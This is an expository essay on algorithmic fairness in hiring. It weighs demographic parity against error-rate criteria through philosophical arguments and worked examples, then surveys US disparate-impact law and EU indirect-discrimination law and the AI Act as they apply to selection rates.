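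Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally. They propose that people have a right to be treated as individuals, which carries some weight even when other considerations override it. Judging people by how others behaved may infringe this right, and fairness may then require extra conditions on who bears the harm of wrong predictions. Hedden's example cannot rule out such conditions, because it involves only probabilities based on the individual case. Viganò and colleagues compare the example to finding a healthy red whale, which would show that whales in general need not be blue to be healthy, though one species might still need to be.

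The reply is a good answer to anyone who infers from the coins that unequal error rates in a real risk score do not matter. It gives demographic parity much less support, because it concerns people who suffer from wrong predictions about them, and a perfect classifier makes none. Viganò and colleagues give equalized odds as an example of what fairness might require, and a perfect classifier always satisfies it.

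### Objections that apply to more than parity

Räz finds the case against independence rather weak and argues that independence plays a distinctive role in thinking about fairness. His conference talk on the subject covered gerrymandering, why separation is insufficient, and the effect of small increases in accuracy.

Gerrymandering here means choosing people within a group so that the group's overall rate looks acceptable. *Fairness Through Awareness* raised this as an objection to parity. Strotherm and colleagues give the example of an employer who rejects women with children, and point out that criteria based on error rates allow this too. The interview selects 24 of the 30 suited people in group B. If six of those 30 have children, an employer could reject exactly those six and keep the true positive rate at 80%, the same as in group A.

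Hardt, Price and Srebro favour equalized odds partly because it becomes easier to satisfy as predictions improve, but an improvement is guaranteed to help only when it makes the predictions perfect. An employer that switched from the interview to the practical test would make 26 errors in 200 decisions instead of 29, but would violate equalized odds, which the interview satisfies.

The objection about careless selection applies more strongly to parity than to equalized odds, which an employer will usually violate by choosing at random in only one group. But the objection shows only that parity is not enough for fairness.

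None of these replies shows that the perfect classifier is unfair. It rejects no suited applicants, with or without children, and it selects accurately in both groups. A defender of parity who rejects it needs a positive reason for equal acceptance rates. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) cites Räz for one such reason, that using independence may help reduce historical inequalities. It then objects that a dropout model that satisfies independence ignores students' true tendency to drop out. The reason and the objection address different questions, namely what a school should achieve and what a model should predict.

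### Predicting an outcome and allocating a good

A prediction is correct if it matches what happens, but jobs and loans are things people want, and a correct prediction does not settle who should get them. Hedden relies on this distinction between predictions and decisions when he argues that an algorithm can be fair even when people use it unfairly, and that the best remedy may lie outside the algorithm, for example in reparations or the tax code. He also mentions using different risk thresholds for different groups when deciding on bail or loans. Someone could therefore agree with Hedden about predictions and still want equal selection rates in decisions.

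The difference is easiest to see when suited applicants outnumber jobs. Suppose the employer has 60 jobs for the 90 suited applicants. With perfect predictions, it knows who is suited but still has to choose which 60 to hire. A lottery among the suited would hire about 40 people from group A and 20 from group B. Parity would hire 30 from each group. All 60 would still be suited, so the employer would lose nothing, and the objection that parity wastes accuracy would no longer apply. The objection that parity treats people unequally would still apply, because a suited person would have a 50% chance of being hired in group A and a 100% chance in group B.

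The same prediction can also be a benefit in one setting and a burden in another. If a school gives extra tuition to students whom a model flags as likely to drop out, being flagged helps them. But *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* warns that instructors may lower their expectations of flagged students, which hurts their results. Whether equal flagging rates spread help or harm therefore depends on how a school treats the students it flags. A paper in *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness Nov 2020* (2020) bases the choice of criterion on whether the decisions and the actual outcomes count as benefits or as reasons that justify inequality.

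Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that debates about making algorithms fair are misdirected. In his view, an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people, so critics should examine the organisations and politics around it. This argument counts against defending a classifier for its perfect accuracy as much as against attacking it for unequal selection rates.

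### Potential, ability and injustice

Differences in accurate labels may have unjust causes. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi build on this idea in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*. Friedler and colleagues had distinguished people's real qualities from the data that represent them. Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage, the potential people are born with, which they take from the political philosopher John Rawls.

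| Stage | Hiring example | What can create a gap before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Innate potential | Capacity to become good at sales | "Life's bias", such as unequal schools or family income |
| Realised ability | Skill at sales when applying | "Measurement bias", such as a test that suits one group |
| Observed data | CV, test score, interview | The decision rule |
| Decision | Job offer or rejection | |

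A lending example from the researcher Reuben Binns shows the difference between the two biases. Suppose women's records show fewer repaid loans than men's. Lenders may have given men more time to pay, in which case the records misrepresent how reliable women are. Or women may more often be single parents and really find it harder to repay. In that case the records are accurate, but a social arrangement has produced the difference.

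Hertweck and colleagues see the same reason to correct for biased measurements and for the circumstances people grew up in, which is that people are not responsible for either. If it is unfair for someone to lose a loan because of a biased measurement, it seems unfair for them to lose it because of those circumstances.

But not every influence on people's abilities is unjust. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities for which people are not responsible, but they can accept differences that come from free choices. Others hold that parents do nothing unjust by reading to their children at bedtime, even if this gives the children an advantage and is more common in some cultures. Extra spending on a genetic disease that mainly affects one population is also a form of life's bias, but it reduces an undeserved disadvantage.

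Hertweck and colleagues therefore consider the rule that decision makers should use parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and the differences between them come from measurement bias or unjust life's bias.

In the hiring example, the perfect classifier can fail the rule even though every label is right. Suppose the two groups were born with the same potential, but fewer people in group B could afford unpaid internships, so fewer of them learned the job. If that was unjust, the rule requires equal selection rates. Someone who thinks the difference came from free choices could accept the same labels and reach the opposite conclusion. Hertweck and colleagues find the rule plausible but reject it because of two counterexamples, neither involving measurement bias.

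### A therapy before birth

In the first case, injustice causes a difference between groups, but parity would be wrong. Every fetus has the same initial risk of a painful disorder that greatly shortens life. Pollution during pregnancy raises the risk. Discrimination has kept many mothers in the green group poor, so mothers in that group are more likely than mothers in the orange group to live near chemical factories. As a result, their children develop the disorder more often.

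Suppose an expensive therapy during pregnancy prevents a disorder but leaves the child with a migraine about once a month. A test predicts perfectly which children need the therapy, and children in the green group need it more often. Doctors who follow the test therefore treat that group more often, which violates parity, the requirement that groups be treated at equal rates. The rule still requires parity because the groups had equal potential and the difference between them is unjust.

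Hertweck and colleagues argue that nobody has a claim against the perfect test. Children who would develop the disorder are better off with the therapy, and the others are better off without it. Changing any decision to equalize the rates would harm a child without helping anyone else.

This argument does not depend on adding up benefits across people, because each person already has the decision that is best for them. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total benefit, might accept a loss to one person for larger gains to others, but no such trade takes place here. The pollution is still unjust, but reducing it would address that injustice in a way that giving healthy children migraines would not.

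Hertweck and colleagues answer the objection that the case is unusual because the therapy harms anyone who does not need it. They argue that other favourable decisions can also do harm. A university course can be too demanding for a student, and a prisoner who reoffends on parole may return to prison with a worse record. An unsuited employee might also be worse off after failing at a job, but many unsuited applicants would reasonably want the chance, so the hiring example is less clear than the medical one.

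### Rescue drones

In the second counterexample, parity seems right although no injustice caused the difference between the groups. A flood hits a city and its suburbs. Most people in the orange group live in the crowded city, and most in the green group live in the suburbs, because people in each group mildly prefer neighbours like themselves. A rescue system sends drones wherever they are likely to save the most people, so most drones go to the city. As a result, people in the orange group are perhaps ten times as likely to survive.

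Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for parity here, because everyone needs rescue equally and nobody deserves a lower chance of survival for living in a suburb. They admit this example is less conclusive than the medical one, because there is also a moral reason to save as many people as possible. They would accept a compromise between parity and saving the most people.

Suppose the orange and green groups have the same number of people in danger, and there are 120 flights. It takes two flights to the city to save one person in the orange group, and four flights to the suburbs to save one in the green group.

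| Flights to city and suburbs | Orange people saved | Green people saved | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 60 and 60 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 40 and 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Giving everyone an equal chance of rescue saves 20 fewer lives than the most efficient plan. Equal decisions also need not produce equal results. In the middle row, each area receives the same number of flights, but people in the city are still twice as likely to survive.

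The conflict depends on drones being scarce and on uncertainty about where a flight will succeed. If the system could predict perfectly who could be saved and had enough drones to reach them all, it would save them all. Green residents could then complain about the flood defences, but not about a drone that went to someone else. The example therefore supports parity in distributing scarce help more strongly than it counts against being right about everyone.

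### Benefits, claims and patterns of justice

Hertweck and colleagues conclude that asking why groups differ is not enough, and that the effect of decisions on people also matters. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* (2022) likewise argues that fairness depends on what an outcome is worth to a person and on their moral claim to it. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, turn these ideas into a general method for constructing fairness criteria. An auditor must decide:

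- how much each combination of decision and label benefits or harms a person, called utility;
- which social groups to compare;
- which feature J, if any, gives people different claims to the benefit, such as need or merit;
- what pattern a just distribution follows.

The most familiar pattern is equality. It requires people with equal claims to have the same expected utility U in every group:

E(U | J=j, A=a) = E(U | J=j, A=b).

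Suppose selection is worth 1 to everyone and rejection is worth 0, so that a group's expected utility is its selection rate. If everyone has the same claim, demographic parity follows. If the label determines people's claims, separation follows. If only people with a positive label have a claim, equal true positive rates follow. The perfect classifier fails demographic parity and passes the other two criteria, so the disagreement about it is over whether the label determines people's claims.

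Equality is one of several possible patterns. Maximin, which Baumann and colleagues trace to Rawls, chooses the rule that is best for the worst-off group. Prioritarianism adds up the groups' utilities but gives the worst-off group extra weight. Sufficientarianism requires only that every group reach a minimum.

In the therapy example, suppose each group has 1,000 pregnancies, and 20 children in the green group and 10 in the orange group would develop the disorder. Let the migraines count as −1, the untreated disorder as −10 and a healthy life without therapy as 0.

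| Decision rule | Treatment rates, green and orange | Total utility, green | Total utility, orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat exactly those who need it | 2% and 1% | −20 | −10 |
| Also treat ten healthy orange children | 2% and 2% | −20 | −20 |
| Leave ten ill green children untreated | 1% and 1% | −110 | −10 |

Treating ten healthy children equalizes both the treatment rates and the utilities, but only by harming the orange group. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Baumann and colleagues list it among the weaknesses of criteria that require equality. Leaving ill children untreated also equalizes the rates, but it makes the green group much worse off. Prioritarianism favours the perfect test. Maximin permits both the perfect test and treating the ten healthy children, because the green group's utility is −20 either way.

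The answer can be different for jobs. Suppose the employer has exactly 90 jobs, each worth 1 to whoever gets it, and everyone has the same claim. The perfect classifier gives 60 to group A and 30 to group B. Moving a job from A to B now benefits the worse-off group, so equality, maximin and prioritarianism all favour 45 jobs for each. A sufficientarian who thought a 30% chance was enough would accept the perfect classifier. These calculations leave out the employer's losses from hiring 15 unsuited people, because the method measures only how the decisions affect the applicants.

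This result depends mostly on the assumption that everyone has the same claim. In the medical case, people who need the therapy have a claim to it, and the label records exactly that need. In the flood, everyone's need is equal, so a higher chance of successful rescue gives nobody a stronger claim. In hiring, the suited applicants can appeal to merit, while people in group B who could not afford an internship can appeal to the opportunity they missed. Paid training might meet the second claim better than a job they cannot yet do, and the employer could offer it without turning away anyone who is suited.

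## How discrimination law uses selection rates

In US and EU law, a gap in selection rates can start a discrimination case but does not decide it. The employer may justify the gap, usually by showing that its decisions reflect what the job requires. Comparing selection rates does not require labels, but the employer's justification can lead to a dispute about whether the labels are any good.

### Three steps in a US case

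Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers disparate treatment, which means treating people worse because of one of these characteristics. It also covers disparate impact, which means using an apparently neutral practice that disadvantages one group without sufficient reason.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case summarised in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make the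 requirements lawful.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, a case has up to three steps:

1. The claimant demonstrates that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer demonstrates that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by demonstrating that an alternative practice would have less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

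Suppose group A in the hiring example is men, group B is women, and rejected women sue the employer over its perfect classifier. At the first step, they can show that the classifier selected 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 times.

Claimants must also connect the gap to a specific practice. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the other jobs. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough because the workers had not shown which hiring practice caused the difference. The women in the example can meet this requirement more easily because the classifier made every decision. If an employer combines several procedures, the claimant must show which one causes the gap, unless the procedures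 cannot be separated for analysis. A model that merges hundreds of features into one score might qualify for that exception.

At the second step, the employer will point out that its classifier makes no mistakes. How much this helps depends on the label. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) (the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII) adopted with three other federal agencies, accept three kinds of evidence that a procedure is valid:

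- Criterion-related evidence shows that results predict important elements of job performance.
- Content evidence shows that the procedure is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist.
- Construct evidence shows that the procedure measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job.

If "suited" means that a person performs well, the perfect classifier has the strongest possible criterion-related evidence. If it means only that recruiters chose the person, perfect accuracy shows that the classifier agrees with the recruiters, and the employer still has to show that the recruiters judged well. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) draws on her time as EEOC chair to argue, similarly, that any screening device has to measure what the job requires.

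The third step compares the procedure with its rivals. The table assumes that the label is sound.

| Procedure | Ratio of selection rates | Errors in 200 decisions | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Practical test | 0.33 | 26 | 0.74 |
| Interview | 0.60 | 29 | 0.71 |
| Lottery selecting 40% | 1.00 | 98 on average | 0 |

The Uniform Guidelines tell employers to choose the procedure with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid". An employer that uses the practical test is therefore vulnerable to a legal challenge, because the interview is nearly as accurate and has a much smaller gap in selection rates. The perfect classifier has no such alternative, since any procedure that met the four-fifths rule would make at least 18 errors.

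The claimants could instead challenge how the employer chooses among suited applicants. Suppose again that it has only 60 jobs for the 90 suited applicants. It ranks them by years of experience and hires 50 men and 10 women. If the extra experience does not improve performance, a lottery among the 90 would work equally well and hire about twice as many women. The employer could not defend the ranking by showing that it had predicted perfectly who was suited, because everyone it ranked was suited.

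### The four-fifths rule and its limits

Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The perfect classifier fails the rule because its ratio of selection rates is 0.5. A procedure that fails can still be lawful, because the guidelines accept one with adverse impact if the employer has validated it.

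A gap that passes the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 60% and 57% pass with a ratio of 0.95, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

Conversely, a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. Suppose the employer advertises in new places and attracts another 100 applicants from group B, ten of them suited. The perfect classifier now selects 40 of 200 applicants from group B. Ten more people from the group get jobs, but the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.33, so an employer judged only by the ratio would have a reason not to advertise.

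The guidelines also contain a "bottom line" policy. If the whole hiring process has no adverse impact, the agencies usually do not examine its parts. Suppose a first screening passes 80% of group A and 40% of group B, and an interview then selects 37.5% of the remaining members of group A and 75% of those of group B. The employer hires 30% of each group, so the agencies would normally not examine the screening. They make exceptions, for instance when a procedure helps continue a pattern of job assignments that past discrimination created. The policy governs only what the agencies do, and claimants can still challenge a particular practice under Title VII.

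A software vendor that trains every hiring model to reach a ratio of 0.8 is therefore treating a rule for choosing which procedures to investigate as a legal limit. The model could pass and still be open to challenge, or it could lose accuracy to remove a gap that the employer could have justified. The rule is also not binding legislation. The EEOC (2026) says it can issue such legislation under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Its guidance on selection software, *Title VII and AI* (2023), was likewise a technical assistance document about how existing requirements may apply.

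### The legal risk of equalizing the rates

Title VII forbids employers from using the group-specific thresholds that are usually the most accurate way to reach demographic parity. Since 1991, it has barred them from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also does not require employers to give any group preferential treatment because of an imbalance in their workforce.

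The ban followed a long argument about within-group scoring, which scores applicants by their rank among members of their own group. These scores, such as within-group percentiles, satisfy independence. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* describes how the US Departments of Labor and Justice reached opposite conclusions about whether such adjustments were legal and fair.

An employer can also be held liable for abandoning a test because of its results. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam and threw out the results after white firefighters did better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

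Under this reasoning, stronger evidence that the label measures job performance makes the employer with the perfect classifier less likely to lose a disparate impact case, but it also weakens the employer's legal excuse for changing the results. The employer cannot lawfully close the gap by using group membership to select 30 more people from group B.

Choosing between the practical test and the interview before anyone applies is legally safer, since the same procedure then applies to everyone. The law is less clear on methods that use group membership only in training, to bring the groups' selection rates closer together. The words "otherwise alter the results" could be read to include these methods or to include only changes made after a test.

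### US federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC later decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, objected and pointed to the growing use of AI hiring tools that may be biased.

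On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact is unconstitutional. Its main argument is that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear liability for a statistical gap will make decisions based on race to avoid it, as New Haven did. The government may not require such decisions, and in the office's view it may not pressure employers into them either.

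The office therefore reads disparate impact as a tool for detecting likely intentional discrimination. This affects all three steps of a case:

- The claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The employer needs to show only that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are presumed to be job-related.
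- Any alternative must be equally effective, including in its cost and other burdens.

Under this reading, the perfect classifier and the practical test would both pass easily. The interview would no longer count as an alternative to the test, because it makes three more errors and probably costs more. A classifier that imitates past recruiters might also pass, since hiring people who resemble earlier hires is plausibly connected to the job. The employer would then never have to show that the recruiters were right, so the second step would be much less able to expose bad labels.

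The opinion raises a real problem, because a ratio that triggers costly validation gives employers a reason to watch their selection rates. The office counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements in the Uniform Guidelines for criterion-related studies alone. But the office's reading fits poorly with parts of the law. Title VII requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related, and a presumption in the employer's favour relieves the employer of much of that burden. *Griggs* also imposed liability where the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, since the company introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect.

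The Justice Department overstated employers' protection when it announced that businesses could now use tests related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups get different results. Crowell & Moring points out that the department's opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that private claimants and state agencies can still enforce the doctrine, because only Congress can change the statute.

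Other agencies have also pulled back from disparate impact. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. On 28 October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat arrest and conviction records.

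The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, with effect from January 2027. On that timetable, the four-fifths rule is still in the regulations in December 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission had sent the rescission to the White House for review. The National Law Review notes that the EEOC does not expect its action to affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, and that courts may continue to use the guidelines' validation principles.

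The data needed for the comparison may also disappear. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers give the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers by job category. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the requirement dates from 1966 and that the EEOC considers it unnecessary and burdensome. These reports count workers, not applicants, so they don't show selection rates. A separate plan would end the duty to keep records of how selection procedures affect each group, and without those records nobody could check whether selection rates are equal. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that some state laws may still require employers to collect such data.

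Some states and cities, by contrast, now require audits of hiring software. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since 2023, requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools and a public summary of the results. The summary gives each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require a measure of accuracy. The perfect classifier would have a ratio of 0.5 for group B, as would a biased tool with the same selection rates.

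### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) traces indirect discrimination to *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, a case about a company that gave a pension only to full-time workers. The rule did not mention sex, but it put women at a disadvantage where far more women than men worked part-time. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to justify the rule by objective factors unrelated to sex.

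An apparently neutral rule is now indirect discrimination if it would put a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Grazioso and colleagues stress the word "would". The rule doesn't need to have harmed anyone yet, so an auditor can test a classifier before an employer uses it.

If women challenged the perfect classifier under EU law, they would first have to present enough evidence for a court to presume discrimination. Selection rates of 60% and 30% might be enough, but the law sets no fixed ratio, and the evidence need not be statistical. The women may also be able to find out how the decision was made. Grazioso and colleagues cite a 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied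 to them.

The burden of proof then moves to the employer. Hiring people who can do the job is a legitimate aim, and a classifier that identifies them without error is an appropriate means if the label is sound. The employer must also show that the means are necessary, and the women might argue that a less harmful procedure could achieve the same aim. As in the United States, an accurate classifier is a strong defence only if the label measures what the employer legitimately needs.

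A practice that uses accurate data could still be indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of an employer that sets new employees' pay according to their previous salaries. Even if the salary records are correct, using them tends to carry the gender pay gap from one job to the next.

Group-specific thresholds are risky in the EU too. Basing a decision on a protected characteristic is direct discrimination even if the employer means well, with only limited exceptions. The groups an auditor compares also matter. EU law protects more characteristics in employment than in access to goods and services, where it covers only sex and racial or ethnic origin. The Court of Justice has not explicitly recognised discrimination against combinations such as older women. In *Parris*, it found no combined discrimination on grounds of age and sexual orientation where discrimination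 on either ground could not be proved separately.

### Can one measure fit the law?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed conditional demographic disparity as a measure that fits EU law. According to Weerts and colleagues, it was meant to match the Court of Justice's "gold standard" for comparing groups. The case for the measure is that, like the legal test, it starts with who was selected and who was rejected, regardless of whether those decisions were correct, and then accounts for a factor that might justify the difference. Grazioso and colleagues also compare the choice of factor to objective justification.

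In the first case of the certificate example, conditioning on the certificate reduces the disparity to zero, so the employer has to justify only the certificate requirement. In the second case, conditioning leaves a disparity of 0.19 that the requirement cannot explain. A court can therefore use the measure to see how much of the gap a proposed justification accounts for.

However, the measure can remove a gap before anyone has justified it. The Greek police once excluded applicants shorter than 1.70 metres, and in *Kalliri* the Court of Justice treated this as a case of indirect discrimination against women. Suppose that 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are tall enough, and that the police accept exactly these applicants. Women make up 80% of the rejected applicants and 20% of the accepted ones, a disparity of 0.6. Women and men of the same height receive the same decision, so the disparity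 disappears after conditioning on height, which is the criterion the women are challenging.

An auditor who wants to follow the legal order should therefore report the unconditional gap in selection rates first, then condition only on factors the employer has justified. Otherwise, claimants may lose at the first step because of a justification the employer should have had to prove at the second.

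Weerts and colleagues object more generally to looking for a metric that can decide whether a system is lawful. The value that a fairness metric must have usually depends on the case. Courts have to decide which people are in comparable situations, whether a disadvantage is serious enough and whether the employer's means are proportionate, and none of these questions has a fixed numerical answer. Wachter and colleagues accept that the law depends too much on context to automate, so their measure is better understood as evidence for a court than as a substitute for its judgement.

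### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before any dispute arises. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. Developers of these systems must examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures, and the systems must be traceable and monitored throughout their use. According to Grazioso and colleagues, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed these obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

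The Act does not specify a fairness criterion, so a developer that checks for bias under it will have to choose how to measure bias. One developer could compare selection rates and another could compare error rates, and the perfect classifier would fail the first check and pass the second. Technical standards may narrow the choice. Even before the new duties apply, an applicant who believes that hiring software disadvantages their group can rely on the rules against indirect discrimination.
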